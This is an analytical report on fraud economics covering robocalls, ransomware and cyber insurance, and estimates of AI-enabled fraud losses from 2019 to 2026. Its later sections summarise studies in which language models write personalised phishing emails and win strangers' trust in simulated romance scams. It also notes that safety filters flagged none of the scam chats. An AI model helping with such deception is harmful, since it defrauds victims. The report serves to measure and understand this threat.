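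The TRACED Act, which became law on 30 December 2019, told the FCC to make carriers adopt the system on the parts of their networks that use internet technology. Large carriers had to comply by 30 June 2021 and most small ones by mid-2023. The Act also allowed penalties of up to $10,000 for each deliberate illegal call and gave official standing to an industry group that traces suspicious calls back from carrier to carrier. (In 2024 the FCC ruled that its limits on robocalls cover AI-generated voices.)

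Tracing calls to their source has had the clearest success. One operation made more than 5 billion calls about car warranties in three months of 2021. In July 2022 the FCC ordered carriers to refuse its traffic, and car warranty calls fell by 99%. But YouMail's total for all robocalls barely changed, from 50.5 billion in 2021 to 50.3 billion in 2022, and was about 53 billion in 2024.

Robocall complaints to the FTC fell from more than 3.4 million in the 2021 fiscal year to 1.1 million in 2024. A larger share of the remaining calls may have been legitimate, but people who no longer answer also have less to complain about, and the figures cannot separate the two explanations.

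Caller ID authentication has been less effective than its designers hoped, partly because older telephone switches cannot carry the signature. In 2024, fewer than half of calls still had one when they arrived. A larger problem is that a signature verifies the caller's number but not the caller's honesty. A scammer who rents a genuine number from a careless carrier can get an A, the highest rating. Robocallers find false numbers convenient but, unlike the phone cloners of the 1990s, do not need them.

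The FCC has since acted against the carriers that let the calls in. In August 2025 it removed about 1,200 of them from its register, so other carriers must refuse their calls. That year it also proposed rules to extend authentication to older networks and to show recipients the caller's verified name along with the number. Trust had not recovered by 2026, when most people in the Truecaller poll said that fear of fraud had made them ignore important calls or texts.

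### Why the phone system kept running

Robocalls barely affected calls between people who knew each other, because those calls showed up under a name from the contact list. Americans talked on their mobiles for more than two trillion minutes a year both before and after the 2019 peak, and they also needed their phones for messages, maps and banking. Most people lost little by ignoring calls from strangers, and their phones were otherwise as useful as before.

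Carriers had little reason to withdraw service, because most customers pay a flat monthly price whether or not they pick up, so unanswered calls cost the carrier almost nothing. When 900 numbers became more trouble than they were worth, AT&T could close them because they were sold and billed separately. No carrier could do the same with calls from strangers, which are part of ordinary phone service.

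Robocalls made it harder for honest callers to reach people who didn't know them, and callers who had other ways to get in touch used them. Clinics text patients before calling, and banks send alerts through their apps. A small firm calling a new customer, or a health worker with an urgent result and only a phone number, has fewer options. Since September 2025, iPhone owners have been able to have software ask unknown callers for their name and reason for calling before the phone rings.

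## Ransomware and the cyber-insurance market, 2016 to 2024

The frauds described so far cost banks, shops and phone companies a lot of money but insurers very little. Ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, hit insurers directly. Between 2020 and 2022 it made cyber insurance in the United States scarce and more than twice as expensive. Prices were falling by mid-2023, after high premiums had attracted new insurers. The episode delayed the growth of insurance cover by about two years, but it probably did little to slow firms' use of computers.

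### What a cyber policy covers

A cyber policy pays for the policyholder's own losses and for claims that customers bring against the policyholder. After a data breach, it usually pays for investigating the breach, restoring the data and notifying the people affected. After a ransomware attack, it usually pays for the response and often for the ransom, according to GAO's *Cyber Insurance* (2022). Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the south-eastern United States, expected its insurance to cover the $4.4 million ransom it paid in 2021. Policies also replace income lost while systems are down. Such losses made up more than half the value of the insurer Allianz's cyber claims from 2015 to mid-2021.

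Firms can buy a stand-alone cyber policy or add cyber cover to a general business policy. In 2024, add-ons made up 55% of US cyber policies but only 4% of premiums, according to the NAIC's *Report on the Cybersecurity Insurance Market* (2025), which draws on data that insurers file with state regulators.

### Why one attack can reach every client

Insurance works best when losses happen to policyholders at random and one at a time. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million, and charges each $15,000. It collects $15 million and expects to pay out $10 million. If the losses are independent, claims will exceed $20 million less than once in 500 years.

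Now suppose that all 1,000 firms run the same program, and that the only danger is a flaw in it, which criminals have a 1% chance of exploiting in any year. The expected payout is still $10 million a year. But if criminals do exploit the flaw, every client claims at once and the insurer owes $1 billion, about 67 years of premiums.

Something like this has happened on a smaller scale. In June 2017 Russian military intelligence hid malicious code, known as NotPetya, in Ukrainian tax software. It spread around the world and did about $10 billion of damage. Some insurers refused to pay, citing clauses that exclude acts of war, and their clients sued. In July 2021 criminals attacked about 1,500 organisations through a tool made by Kaseya, whose customers manage other firms' computers. A Swedish supermarket chain had to close 800 shops because its tills would not open.

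A property insurer can limit the risk of many claims at once by covering buildings in different cities, because a hurricane hits only one region. This works less well for cyber insurance, because customers in different regions can use the same software and be hit by the same attack.

### Prices double and cover shrinks

In the late 2010s cyber insurance was cheap and easy to buy. *Cyber Insurance and the Ransomware Challenge* (MacColl, Sullivan and colleagues, 2023) describes many new insurers entering a profitable business, where competition cut prices, widened cover and left insurers unable to insist on better security. Demand was growing too. The rise in take-up to 47% by 2020, mentioned earlier, was among clients of Marsh McLennan, the largest insurance broker to American business. Education and health care had some of the highest take-up rates, according to GAO's *Cyber Insurance* (2021).

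Ransomware then made many of these policies unprofitable. By June 2021 it was involved in three-quarters of cyber claims. The loss ratio on stand-alone US policies was 72.5% in 2020 and 65.4% in 2021, according to Dumaual and Rupawala (2022) of S&P Global. Insurers also pay staff and brokers out of premiums. AM Best, an insurance rating agency, estimated in *Best's Market Segment Report* (2022) that claims and expenses together took 98.8% of premiums on stand-alone policies in 2021, so expenses alone took about a third. If they took the same share in 2020, insurers lost about six cents on each dollar of premium that year.

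A price rise of less than 10% would have closed that gap, but claims were still rising. US cyber insurance prices rose 96% year on year in the third quarter of 2021 and 130% in the fourth, according to Marsh's index (Insurance Journal, *Global Commercial Insurance Rates Keep Moderating, With Exception of Cyber*, 2022). British prices rose 92% in the fourth quarter. A brokers' trade body found average rises of more than 25% in each quarter of 2021, or at least 144% compounded over the year, roughly in line with Marsh.

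The table uses the NAIC's figures for insurers based in the United States. The last column divides premiums by policies.

| Year | Premiums | Policies in force | Average premium per policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $2.25 billion | 3.31 million | $680 |
| 2020 | $2.77 billion | 4.02 million | $690 |
| 2021 | $4.80 billion | 3.75 million | $1,280 |
| 2022 | $7.24 billion | 3.91 million | $1,850 |
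| 2023 | $7.25 billion | 4.37 million | $1,660 |
| 2024 | $7.08 billion | 4.37 million | $1,620 |

The number of policies fell by 6.8% in 2021, after growing by 10.6% in 2019 and 21.3% in 2020. If it had grown at even the 2019 rate, it would have reached about 4.4 million in 2021, a level it did not approach until 2023. Some of the missing policies may have been small add-ons that insurers stripped out of general policies, so fewer firms may have lost useful cover than the fall suggests.

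Many insurers also cut the most they would cover for one client, from $10 million to about $5 million, in the second quarter of 2021. Computing's *Insurers cut cyber cover as ransomware losses surge* quotes an underwriter who said that limits of £10 million had halved. Anonymous sources told Reuters that Lloyd's of London, which had around a fifth of the world market, discouraged its members from taking on cyber business in 2022, according to TechRadar's *Insurers are more scared of ransomware attacks than ever*. Lloyd's declined to comment.

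Some insurers added sublimits for ransomware, and coinsurance, which makes the client pay a fixed share of each claim. For example, if a firm has $5 million of cover with a $2.5 million ransomware sublimit and 20% coinsurance, and an attack costs it $4 million, the insurer pays 80% of $2.5 million, or $2 million, and the firm pays the remaining $2 million. Under a $5 million policy without these terms, the firm would have paid only its deductible.

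Insurers pulled back most from health care, education and public bodies. One insurer told GAO that it had chosen not to insure energy companies, partly because it doubted their security. Another was wary of airlines and electricity grids. But infrastructure operators told GAO that they had no difficulty getting cover, and in 2022 GAO still described the effect on the availability of cover as uncertain.

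In France, AXA stopped covering ransom payments in new policies after justice and cybersecurity officials raised concerns at a Senate hearing, according to Covington's *The Ransomware Pandemic* (2022). Critics argue that such cover encourages victims to pay and criminals to attack. In a survey of 5,600 professionals at mid-sized organisations, 89% of recent victims had cyber insurance, compared with 70% of non-victims. But firms often buy cover after an attack, so this gap is weak evidence that insurance attracts attacks. MacColl and colleagues found no compelling evidence that insured victims were much more likely to pay, but they found that attackers used stolen copies of insurance policies to set higher demands.

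### A hard market that did not last

US cyber-insurance prices began to fall in the second quarter of 2023, although AM Best had declared in June 2022 that the hard market was "here to stay". The annual rise in prices had already slowed from 28% in the fourth quarter of 2022 to 11% in the first quarter of 2023, according to Insurance Journal (2023). Prices then fell by 4% in the second quarter and 6% in the third, according to Insurance Journal's *Global Insurance Prices Continue to Stabilize in Q3* (2023). The NAIC dates the first fall to the end of 2024, but the earlier date is more likely to be right because the broker Marsh reported the 2023 falls in its own release, *Insurance prices continue to stabilize* (2023). Prices were still falling in early 2026, although the loss ratio had risen to 53% in 2025, according to Insurance Journal's *US Cyber Insurance Market Sees Flat Premium* (2026).

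High prices ended the shortage by attracting new insurers. An insurer that enters when prices are high can charge those prices but has no old claims to pay, as AM Best's *Best's Market Segment Report* on 2024 points out. Many of the new insurers were "surplus lines" insurers, which can cover unusual risks without the state licence that ordinary insurers need. US cyber premiums at surplus lines insurers rose from $0.74 billion in 2020 to $4.27 billion in 2022.

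The cyber-insurance market did not collapse as premiums rose, perhaps because insurers started checking which customers were high-risk. Akerlof had warned that rising premiums could drive low-risk customers out of an insurance market, leaving insurers with the riskiest ones.

The loss ratio on stand-alone policies fell to 43% in 2022, and the ratio for all US cyber policies was about 49% in 2024, according to figures in *US Cyber-Insurance Premium Growth Slows as Surplus Lines Expand*. Total premiums fell in 2024 for the first time on record. AM Best attributed the decline to lower prices and thought demand was steady.

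### Did better security bring claims down?

Before the hard market, a small firm might have answered as few as four questions to get cover, while large firms could expect interviews, site visits and an inspection of their hardware. Once cover was scarce, insurers could demand more. For *Between a rock and a hard(ening) place*, Mott, Turner and colleagues (2023) spoke to 96 people in insurance, security, ransom negotiation, policy and policing, mostly about the British market. They found that insurers had raised the minimum security they required of clients, particularly for two controls.

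Multi-factor authentication requires a password and a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to the user's phone, so a stolen password alone is not enough to log in. Secure backups let a victim restore its files without paying. By 2019, criminals were already getting around backups by copying the data before locking it and threatening to publish it, so a firm with perfect backups still had a reason to pay.

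Some insurers also refuse claims from clients that failed to maintain adequate security, according to the NAIC's *Report on the Cyber Insurance Market* (2024).

The loss ratio fell in 2022 mostly because premiums grew much faster than claims costs. Premiums for stand-alone cyber policies grew by 91% in 2021 and 62% in 2022, according to S&P Global. Combining that growth with the loss ratios gives a rough estimate that claims costs rose by 50% to 70% in 2021 and by 5% to 12% in 2022. The ranges allow for the delay between writing a policy and earning its premium.

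Better security is one possible explanation for the slowdown in claims. AM Best's *Best's Market Segment Report* (2023) credited price increases, tighter underwriting and a fall in ransomware attacks, but did not estimate how much each contributed. Lower limits and larger deductibles must also have reduced what insurers paid, without preventing attacks.

The next two years are a better test because AM Best reported that ransomware returned to prominence in 2023. Insurers received nearly 27,000 claims in 2022, 33,561 in 2023 and nearly 50,000 in 2024, yet premiums and loss ratios changed little. The average cost of a claim must therefore have fallen, from roughly $120,000 in 2022 to $70,000 in 2024, as one would expect if clients had better backups and recovered faster. Average ransom payments by the broker Aon's US clients also fell by 77% in 2024, which the NAIC's report attributes to improved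 controls and negotiation.

However, larger deductibles would also reduce what insurers pay per claim, and clients may have begun reporting more minor incidents. Insurers paid nothing on about three-quarters of the claims they closed in 2024. Regulators also changed the reporting form that year, which could explain some of the jump in the number of claims.

Better security probably made attacks less expensive, but these figures cannot show by how much. In mid-2023 MacColl and colleagues wrote that its effect on the frequency and severity of attacks "remains to be seen".

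### Who went without

Mott and colleagues found that some organisations could not get workable cover, sometimes because of their industry and regardless of how good their security was. The smallest firms may have avoided the steepest price increases. Brokers told GAO in 2021 that they expected increases of 5% to 10% for small firms with strong security, and larger ones for mid-sized firms and risky industries. Small firms bought less cover than large ones even before the hard market, partly because many underestimated the danger or could not understand the policy wording.

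Some large firms instead set up or expanded a captive, an insurance company that a firm owns to insure itself (Insurance Journal, *Captives, MGAs, MGUs Contribute to Growing Cyber Insurance Market*, 2022). Most captives do not report to the NAIC, so some firms that dropped out of its count were still insured. School districts and small hospitals are unlikely to have the option of forming a captive.

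In *A hostage to fortune* (2023), a British parliamentary committee found a "woeful" lack of cover and unaffordable premiums, according to Sims. It proposed a reinsurance scheme for major attacks, modelled on Flood Re, which helps insurers cover homes at risk of flooding. The government declined to intervene in the market and said its cyber strategy should lower premiums by reducing claims. In its reply, *Government's "ostrich strategy" in response to large and imminent national cyber-threat*, the committee named local authorities and small companies as victims that could not afford cover.

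These sources show that some organisations wanted cover and could not get it, but not how many. Only 43% of British businesses had any cyber insurance in 2022, and many of the rest had probably never tried to buy it.

### Did firms use fewer computers?

Firms never needed cyber insurance to use computers. In 2020, after four years of rising take-up, more than half of Marsh's clients had not bought cyber cover through it, though presumably all of them used computers. A firm that lost its policy in 2021 was in the same position as the many firms that had always operated without one.

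Premiums were also small relative to firms' revenue. Brokers told GAO in 2021 that mid-sized firms paid from about $5,000 to more than $10,000 for each million dollars of cover. A firm with revenue of $100 million that bought $5 million of cover at the $10,000 rate would have paid $50,000. After a 130% rise it would have paid $115,000, or a little over 0.1% of its revenue. That increase would be unwelcome, but hardly a reason to close an online shop or cancel a move to the cloud.

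Operators of pipelines, power grids and hospitals had among the most to lose from an attack. GAO found in 2022 that infrastructure operators were still expanding their use of networked systems and that the pandemic had led them to control more equipment remotely. Both changes made them easier to attack.

The pandemic also makes the question harder to answer. It pushed firms to work and sell online just as insurance became scarce, so a modest slowdown caused by insurance might not show up in the totals. Such a slowdown would most likely appear among suppliers whose customers require them to carry cyber cover, since losing a policy could mean losing a contract.

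Some of the new requirements may even have sped up investment in technology, because a firm that needed multi-factor authentication to get a policy had to replace any system that could not support it.

### Extortion and deception

Ransomware is a poor guide to AI-enabled fraud in one important respect. A ransomware attack can begin with a phishing email, but the damage comes from software on the victim's network, and technical controls can block that software or repair the damage. A thief who uses a cloned voice to persuade an accounts clerk to make a transfer does not need to break in, because the clerk is authorised to make payments and will pass every login check. Backups cannot recover the money.

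Insurers were already more cautious about covering deception. An example policy in GAO's 2021 report has an overall limit of $1 million but a limit of only $250,000 for social engineering and wire-transfer fraud. With a cap that low, a wave of convincing fake calls would cost insurers less than ransomware did and leave victims with more of the loss.

Ransomware frightened insurers even though victims reported only $49 million in losses from it to the FBI in 2021, compared with $2.4 billion from business email compromise. The ransomware figure leaves out lost business and repairs, which made up much of what insurers paid, and many victims reported no loss at all. Still, the comparison suggests that insurers may respond more to losses that are hard to predict and could hit many clients at once than to the total stolen.

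The risk that one attack will hit many firms at once is the part of the ransomware episode most likely to carry over to AI. Insurers can price ordinary scams, even in large numbers, because they usually hit one victim at a time. But if thousands of firms give the same AI model access to their payments, a trick that works on one firm's model may work on all of them, much as one break-in at Kaseya reached 1,500 organisations. Insurers would then have the same reason to exclude AI losses as they had to exclude cyber war.

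## The size of AI-enabled fraud, 2019 to 2026

People who mentioned AI in their complaints to the FBI reported losing $893 million in 2025, about 4% of all reported losses that year. The true cost to Americans was probably several billion dollars, because most victims never report the fraud to the government and many cannot tell whether the scammer used AI. Fraud as a whole is growing by about 25% a year, but it grew faster before chatbots and voice cloning became widely available, so the totals do not show a separate wave caused by AI.

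### Early cases and forecasts

In March 2019 the chief executive of a British energy firm took a call from a man who sounded like his boss at the German parent company. The caller told him to pay €220,000 (about $243,000) to a Hungarian supplier within the hour, and he did. Later that day the caller asked for a second payment, this time from an Austrian number, and the executive grew suspicious and refused. The firm's insurer, Euler Hermes, covered the loss and told the Wall Street Journal that the caller had used AI software to imitate the boss. This became the standard first example of a voice deepfake (a fake voice, image or video that AI generates), but the evidence was mostly that the victim had recognised his boss's slight German accent and way of speaking, which a good mimic might also have reproduced.

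The best-known case came in early 2024, at the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm. A finance employee received a message about a secret transaction and suspected a scam, but dropped those doubts after a video call with people who looked and sounded like the firm's finance chief and several colleagues. Everyone else on the call was fake, according to the Hong Kong police. The employee made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million, or about $25 million.

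In May 2024 the Center for Financial Services at Deloitte, a consulting firm, forecast that generative AI could push American fraud losses from $12.3 billion in 2023 to $40 billion in 2027. It estimated losses from email fraud alone at $11.5 billion by 2027 if criminals adopted AI aggressively.

Deloitte's starting figure of $12.3 billion is close to the $12.5 billion that victims reported to the FBI for 2023, so the bureau's later totals are a fair test of Deloitte's projection. Steady growth to $40 billion in 2027 would have taken losses past $22 billion in 2025. Victims reported $16.6 billion in 2024 and $20.9 billion in 2025, only slightly behind that pace. To reach $40 billion in 2027, reported losses would now have to grow by 38% a year, compared with 26% in 2025.

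Even if the forecast comes close, AI may not be the reason. Reported losses grew 44% a year from 2020 to 2023, from $4.2 billion to $12.5 billion, and ChatGPT appeared only at the end of 2022. From 2023 to 2025 they grew 29% a year. Extending the 2020–2023 trend would have predicted about $26 billion for 2025, more than victims reported.

The email forecast looks much less accurate. Business email compromise, the category that includes the Arup and 2019 frauds, cost victims $2.95 billion in 2023 and $3.05 billion in 2025. Email fraud losses would have to nearly quadruple in two years to reach the forecast $11.5 billion. Only 135 of the 2025 complaints mentioned AI, and their combined losses were $30 million, slightly more than Arup lost in one fraud.

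### What AI changes for a swindler

Before AI, a fraudster could send everyone the same crude message or spend hours researching one victim. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (2026), Czybik, Kouam and colleagues tested a program that took an email address, collected personal information about its owner and wrote a message to fit. They sent the results to 7,700 people. The personalised messages drew nearly three times as many clicks as generic ones and cost about three US cents each, according to Phishing Tackle, a security company's blog.

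Three cents a message is very little compared with a skilled swindler's wages, but a lot for spam. A million messages would cost $30,000, or 375 times the $80 that spammers for hire once charged. Even if three times as many people clicked, each click would cost 125 times as much. That is too expensive for selling counterfeit pills. It is profitable only when one victim may hand over thousands of dollars, so personalised messages should help most with frauds that already take a lot from each victim.

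A smaller experiment, reported in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), compared AI with human experts by dividing 101 people into four groups. Of those who received an ordinary scam email, 12% clicked the link. Personalised emails drew clicks from 54% when human experts wrote them, 54% when AI did all the work, and 56% when a person helped the AI. The AI's research on its targets was accurate in 88% of cases. With only about 25 people in each group, the true rate behind a result of 54% could be anywhere from about 35% to 73%, so the experiment shows that AI was far better than a crude scam, but not that it matched the experts. Stronger evidence that AI can match professionals comes from a study of 9,000 people at a large university, in which AI-written emails that seemed to come from inside the university worked as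 well as ones by communications professionals, according to *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* (2026).

All three experiments measured clicks or similar responses, not financial losses. A click alone often does no harm, because modern security software blocks many attacks that depend on one. Tripling clicks would triple losses only if the extra people who clicked were as easy to deceive at every later step as the others.

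AI also lets scammers work in languages they do not speak. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked in romance-baiting operations in South-East Asia, most of them survivors of human trafficking. In romance-baiting, a stranger builds a friendship or romance by text over weeks, then steers the victim to a fake cryptocurrency platform. The interviewers began asking about AI in late 2024, and all 34 people they asked described daily use of ChatGPT. Workers used it to polish drafts, suggest replies based on the chat so far, and write fluent Arabic, French or Portuguese. They also routinely used face-swapping software in short video calls to convince victims that the person in the photos was real.

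None of the insiders described a scam that AI ran from start to finish. In one Myanmar operation of about 300 people, 87% of the staff found victims and won their trust. This work is mostly scripted text and looks easy to automate, but insiders said that trafficked workers still cost less than access to AI models. Managers also reserved the last stage, when the victim hands over the money, for their most skilled people.

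The interviews ended in 2025, so cost may be less of an obstacle now. Still, Eric Huber, an investigator at TD Bank, gave a similar account at a security conference in August 2026. According to SmarterArticles' *The AI Fraud Factory* (2026), he showed software that tracks each victim like a sales prospect and suggests the next reply, and he said that such tools "help some poor person do the scamming".

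Gressel's team tested whether an AI program could win a victim's trust on its own. For a week, 22 volunteers recruited through one university and its contacts texted every day with two strangers they believed were human. One was a university employee with six hours of training, and the other was the AI. Both followed a seven-day plan based on real scam manuals, and on the last day each asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. About ten of the 22 volunteers (46%) agreed when the AI asked, and four (18%) agreed when the human asked. The volunteers also rated the AI as more trustworthy and sent it most of their messages.

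Six extra agreements among 22 people is weak evidence. The human partners were also less practised than real scam workers and had much less reason to try hard, and agreeing to install a free app is a much smaller commitment than sending a stranger one's savings. But volunteers praised the AI as a good listener, and the middle weeks of this scam consist largely of listening. AI could probably change fraud most in this stage of long, patient conversation, because human labour is its main cost.

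### What victims reported to the FBI

The FBI received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, with losses of $20.877 billion. The 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI accounted for about 2% of all complaints and 4% of the losses. The FBI's annual report for 2025 was the first to include a section on AI, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*.

| Type of crime | Losses, 2023 | Losses, 2025 | 2025 losses in complaints that mention AI | AI share |
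|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $4.57 billion | $8.65 billion | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $2.95 billion | $3.05 billion | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Tech support fraud | $0.92 billion | $2.13 billion | $19 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and confidence fraud | $0.65 billion | $0.93 billion | $19 million | 2.0% |
| Government impersonation | $0.39 billion | $0.80 billion | $7 million | 0.9% |
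| Fake jobs | $0.07 billion | $0.36 billion | $13 million | 3.5% |
| All complaints | $12.5 billion | $20.9 billion | $893 million | 4.3% |

Complaints that mention AI have a higher average loss (about $40,000, against $20,700 for all complaints) because investment fraud makes up 71% of the money lost in them. Within a single type of crime, the difference is smaller and sometimes reversed. The average investment loss was $145,000 when the victim mentioned AI and $117,000 when the victim did not. In tech support and romance fraud, complaints that mentioned AI had lower average losses than the rest.

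The bureau applies the label "AI related" to any complaint that mentions AI, so the count can be too high or too low. Some of the $632 million may come from frauds *about* AI. Someone who sells shares in a fake AI trading program may use no AI, but the victim's complaint will mention AI. The FTC's testimony to Congress, *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026), notes that false claims about AI products have become more common.

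Undercounting is probably the larger error. A victim who received a well-written email cannot know that a chatbot wrote it, and the FBI concludes that many victims of investment fraud do not realise how much AI the swindlers used. People over 60 filed 20% of all complaints but only 14% of those that mentioned AI, perhaps because older victims are less likely to suspect it.

### From complaints to all victims

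Most victims never appear in the FBI's figures. Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026) reports a survey of 5,173 US adults from January and February 2026. Banks, phone companies and Meta helped to fund it. Of those surveyed, 6% said that someone had deceived them into losing money in 2025, which would be about 15.1 million people. Victims reported only 13% of scams to the FTC or federal law enforcement. The share was 20% for scams that cost $2,000 or more, and 3% for those that cost less than $125.

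Gallup estimated total losses at $68 billion. The comparable official figure is $15.9 billion, the total losses in the 3 million reports in the FTC's database for 2025. That database includes reports from the FBI, so adding the two agencies' totals would count some losses twice.

Gallup also asked whether the scam had involved AI or a deepfake, and 12% of victims or members of their households said that it had. If those scams were of average size, they cost about $8 billion (12% of $68 billion), roughly nine times the FBI's count. Twelve per cent of the 15.1 million victims is 1.8 million people, about 80 times the number of complaints to the FBI that mentioned AI. We would expect the gap to be much wider for victims than for losses if most AI scams, like most other scams, took a few hundred dollars and the victims told only their bank.

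The $8 billion is a rough figure. Gallup's 95% confidence interval for total losses runs from $33 billion to $114 billion, because a few large losses dominate the average. The median loss was $500. Each person in the survey represents about 52,000 adults, so one respondent who lost $100,000 adds about $5 billion to the national estimate. The 12% comes from 472 households and could be about three and a half points too high or too low. Combining the low ends of both ranges, and then the high ends, gives roughly $3 billion to $18 billion.

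AI scams may also be larger than average. In the FBI's data, losses per complaint are about twice as high when the complaint mentions AI. If the same is true of the scams in Gallup's total, AI scams would account for 21% of it, or $14 billion.

| Estimate of US losses to AI-enabled fraud, 2025 | Amount | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| FBI complaints that mention AI | $0.9 billion | Every victim complained and knew |
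| Consumer Federation of America | $6.3 billion | AI victims complain as often as others |
| Gallup's share times Gallup's total | $8 billion | AI scams are of average size |
| The same, with AI scams twice as large | $14 billion | The FBI's ratio holds for all victims |
| The same, at the edges of Gallup's margins | $3 billion to $18 billion | AI scams are of average size |

The Consumer Federation estimated that online crime cost Americans $148.2 billion, about seven times what the FBI counted (beSpacific, *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes*, 2026). Its figure for AI-enabled fraud is also about seven times the FBI's. The federation seems to have scaled up both FBI figures by the same factor, so its estimate adds no independent evidence about the AI share.

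The FTC has published an even higher estimate, that fraud could have cost consumers as much as $195.9 billion in 2024. Twelve per cent of that would be about $24 billion. But a total that large is plausible only if many people with big losses don't report them, and Gallup found that victims report big losses more often than small ones.

Survey results also depend heavily on the question. In a survey by Experian, a company that sells identity checks, close to one in five people said they had lost money to online fraud in the past year (Apetrei, 2026, *Experian links AI adoption to rising fraud exposure in latest report*). That is three times Gallup's rate. Yet AP-NORC's *Fifty-eight percent of adults report receiving scam attempts daily* (2026) found that only 17% of American adults had *ever* given money to a scammer. Experian's question may have covered stolen card numbers, which Gallup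 told people to leave out. Gallup's narrower definition, being deceived into losing money, fits this subject better.

Victims' judgement of whether a scam used AI is the weakest part of the calculation. Players in Müller and Choong's voice game often mistook real recordings for fakes and vice versa. Someone who has just lost money to a familiar-sounding voice may prefer to blame a machine, but a victim of a fake web shop has little reason to wonder whether AI wrote the product descriptions. Websites that collected personal or payment details featured in 40% of the scams in Gallup's survey.

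Even the high figures are small for the purposes of the decision rule. Eight billion dollars is about $30 a year for each American adult, and $18 billion is about $66. Even before any refund, both amounts are much less than the value of a service worth $300 a year.

### Fraud that would have happened anyway

If AI-enabled fraud includes every scheme in which criminals used AI to polish a message, the share is far above 12%. Victims reported losing $7.2 billion to cryptocurrency investment fraud in 2025, and the FBI attributes most of this fraud to criminal organisations in South-East Asia. If these organisations all use ChatGPT as routinely as the insiders whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed, AI had some part in about a third of the losses in the FBI's report.

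But investment fraud was already growing quickly before ChatGPT was released on November 30, 2022. In the bureau's earlier reports, investment losses more than doubled from $1.45 billion in 2021 to $3.31 billion in 2022. Many of the people who lost money in 2025 would have encountered the same swindlers without AI, though the swindlers' grammar would have been slightly worse.

The experiments allow a rough guess at how much AI added. If a method succeeds with a share *a* of its targets when AI helps and a share *b* when it does not, then AI is responsible for 1 − *b*/*a* of the money taken. That share is 1 − 18/46, or 61%, in the week-long experiment, and 67% for the personalised emails, which drew three times the clicks. It is zero when AI is compared with the human experts in the study by Heiding and colleagues. Applying these shares to the $8 billion estimate gives between zero and about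 $5 billion.

The answer depends on whom the AI replaces, since it adds little to an operation that already has skilled writers and a lot to one that sends crude messages or writes in a language its workers barely know. The calculation also assumes that AI doesn't change the number of attempts. If cheap messages and translation let swindlers reach people they would otherwise have ignored, AI is responsible for all the money those people lose, and the true addition could exceed $5 billion.

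### Other countries and the AI companies

Losses in some other rich countries did not rise after these tools arrived. Australia's National Anti-Scam Centre counted losses of A$3.1 billion in 2022, A$2.7 billion in 2023 and A$2.0 billion in 2024. UK Finance, the British banks' trade body, counted about £1.17 billion stolen in both 2023 and 2024. Chatbots and voice cloning were as easy to get in Australia and Britain as in the United States, so if AI alone were driving losses up, losses should have risen there too.

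This comparison has limits. Both countries had stepped up their efforts against scams, and British banks had to refund many victims from October 2024, so losses might have fallen further without AI. Two years of data from the early period of generative AI are also weak evidence about the effect of the tools available in 2026. But the comparison shows that policy and banking practice can outweigh any losses AI was adding at the time.

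Legis1 cites an estimate of $442 billion in worldwide scam losses in 2025. Based on Gallup's figure, Americans would account for about 15% of that.

AI companies see some of the misuse directly. In August 2025 Anthropic described a Telegram chatbot that offered AI tools to romance scammers and had more than 10,000 users a month. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that people used ChatGPT up to three times as often to check whether something was a scam as to run one.

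Threat reports of this kind describe cases and closed accounts. The companies that publish them cannot see what happens after a swindler copies a reply into another app, or monitor models that criminals run on their own computers. Detecting fraud is hard even on the companies' own services, because the conversations look innocent. When Gressel and colleagues ran romance-baiting chats through three widely used safety filters, the filters flagged none of them. The reports are therefore good evidence that swindlers use AI in many ways, but they don't reliably measure how much money it brings in.

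### Is there a wave?

If AI caused a wave of fraud, total losses should rise above their earlier trend. The number of victims should grow faster than the average loss, because cheaper attempts make small targets worth pursuing. Frauds that depend on conversation or impersonation should grow fastest, and the share of victims who mention AI should rise.

Total losses show no such acceleration. Losses reported to the FBI grew by 64% in 2021, 49% in 2022, 21% in 2023, 33% in 2024 and 26% in 2025. Growth rose only in 2024, and even then it stayed well below its rate before ChatGPT. But we can't rule out from these figures that growth would have slowed further without AI.

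The number of victims gives a little more support to the idea of a wave. Complaints to the FBI rose by 17% in 2025, from the 859,532 that HSToday gives for 2024, while the average loss rose by 7%. Reports to the FTC rose by about 15%. But easier reporting would raise these counts just as cheaper scams would. And the FTC attributes the nearly 430% rise in losses in its data since 2020 largely to people who lost $100,000 or more.

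Trends by type of crime give mixed evidence of AI's role. Government impersonation and tech support fraud both more than doubled between 2023 and 2025, and losses to fake jobs rose fivefold. All three depend on impersonation and conversation. But business email compromise, which seems ideally suited to voice cloning, grew by 3%, and hardly any of the people who lost money to government impersonation or tech support fraud mentioned AI.

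Phishing losses rose from $19 million in 2023 to $216 million in 2025, but part of the rise may come from a change in how the bureau records cases. Total phishing complaints fell by a third over those two years, while complaints from people over 60 rose from 2,856 to 48,064. Swindlers can hardly have changed their targets that much, so the bureau probably changed its recording. The figures are therefore not clear evidence that fewer but more convincing messages were doing more damage.

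Industry figures from October 2026 also rose, but they don't isolate the effect of AI. Scams' share of fraud dollars grew by ten percentage points, according to PYMNTS's *Scams Gain 10 Percentage Points in Share of Fraud Dollars* (2026). This could reflect a shift from breaking into accounts to persuading their owners, which AI makes easier. It could also reflect stronger account security, which leaves the customer as the easiest way in. Randall (2026), in *AI-assisted fraud costs US financial firms $5.47 per dollar lost*, reports that each dollar of fraud now costs American financial firms $5.47 in total, up from $4.00. The increase could come from new defences as easily as from more fraud.

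A rising share of victims who mention AI would be the most direct sign, but nobody can check for one yet because the FBI has no comparable count for 2023 or 2024 and Gallup's survey covers only 2025. A second year of data from both would show whether the 4% and 12% shares are rising, though some of any increase would come from victims who had learned to suspect AI.

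## Who pays for scams and for the defences, 2022 to 2026

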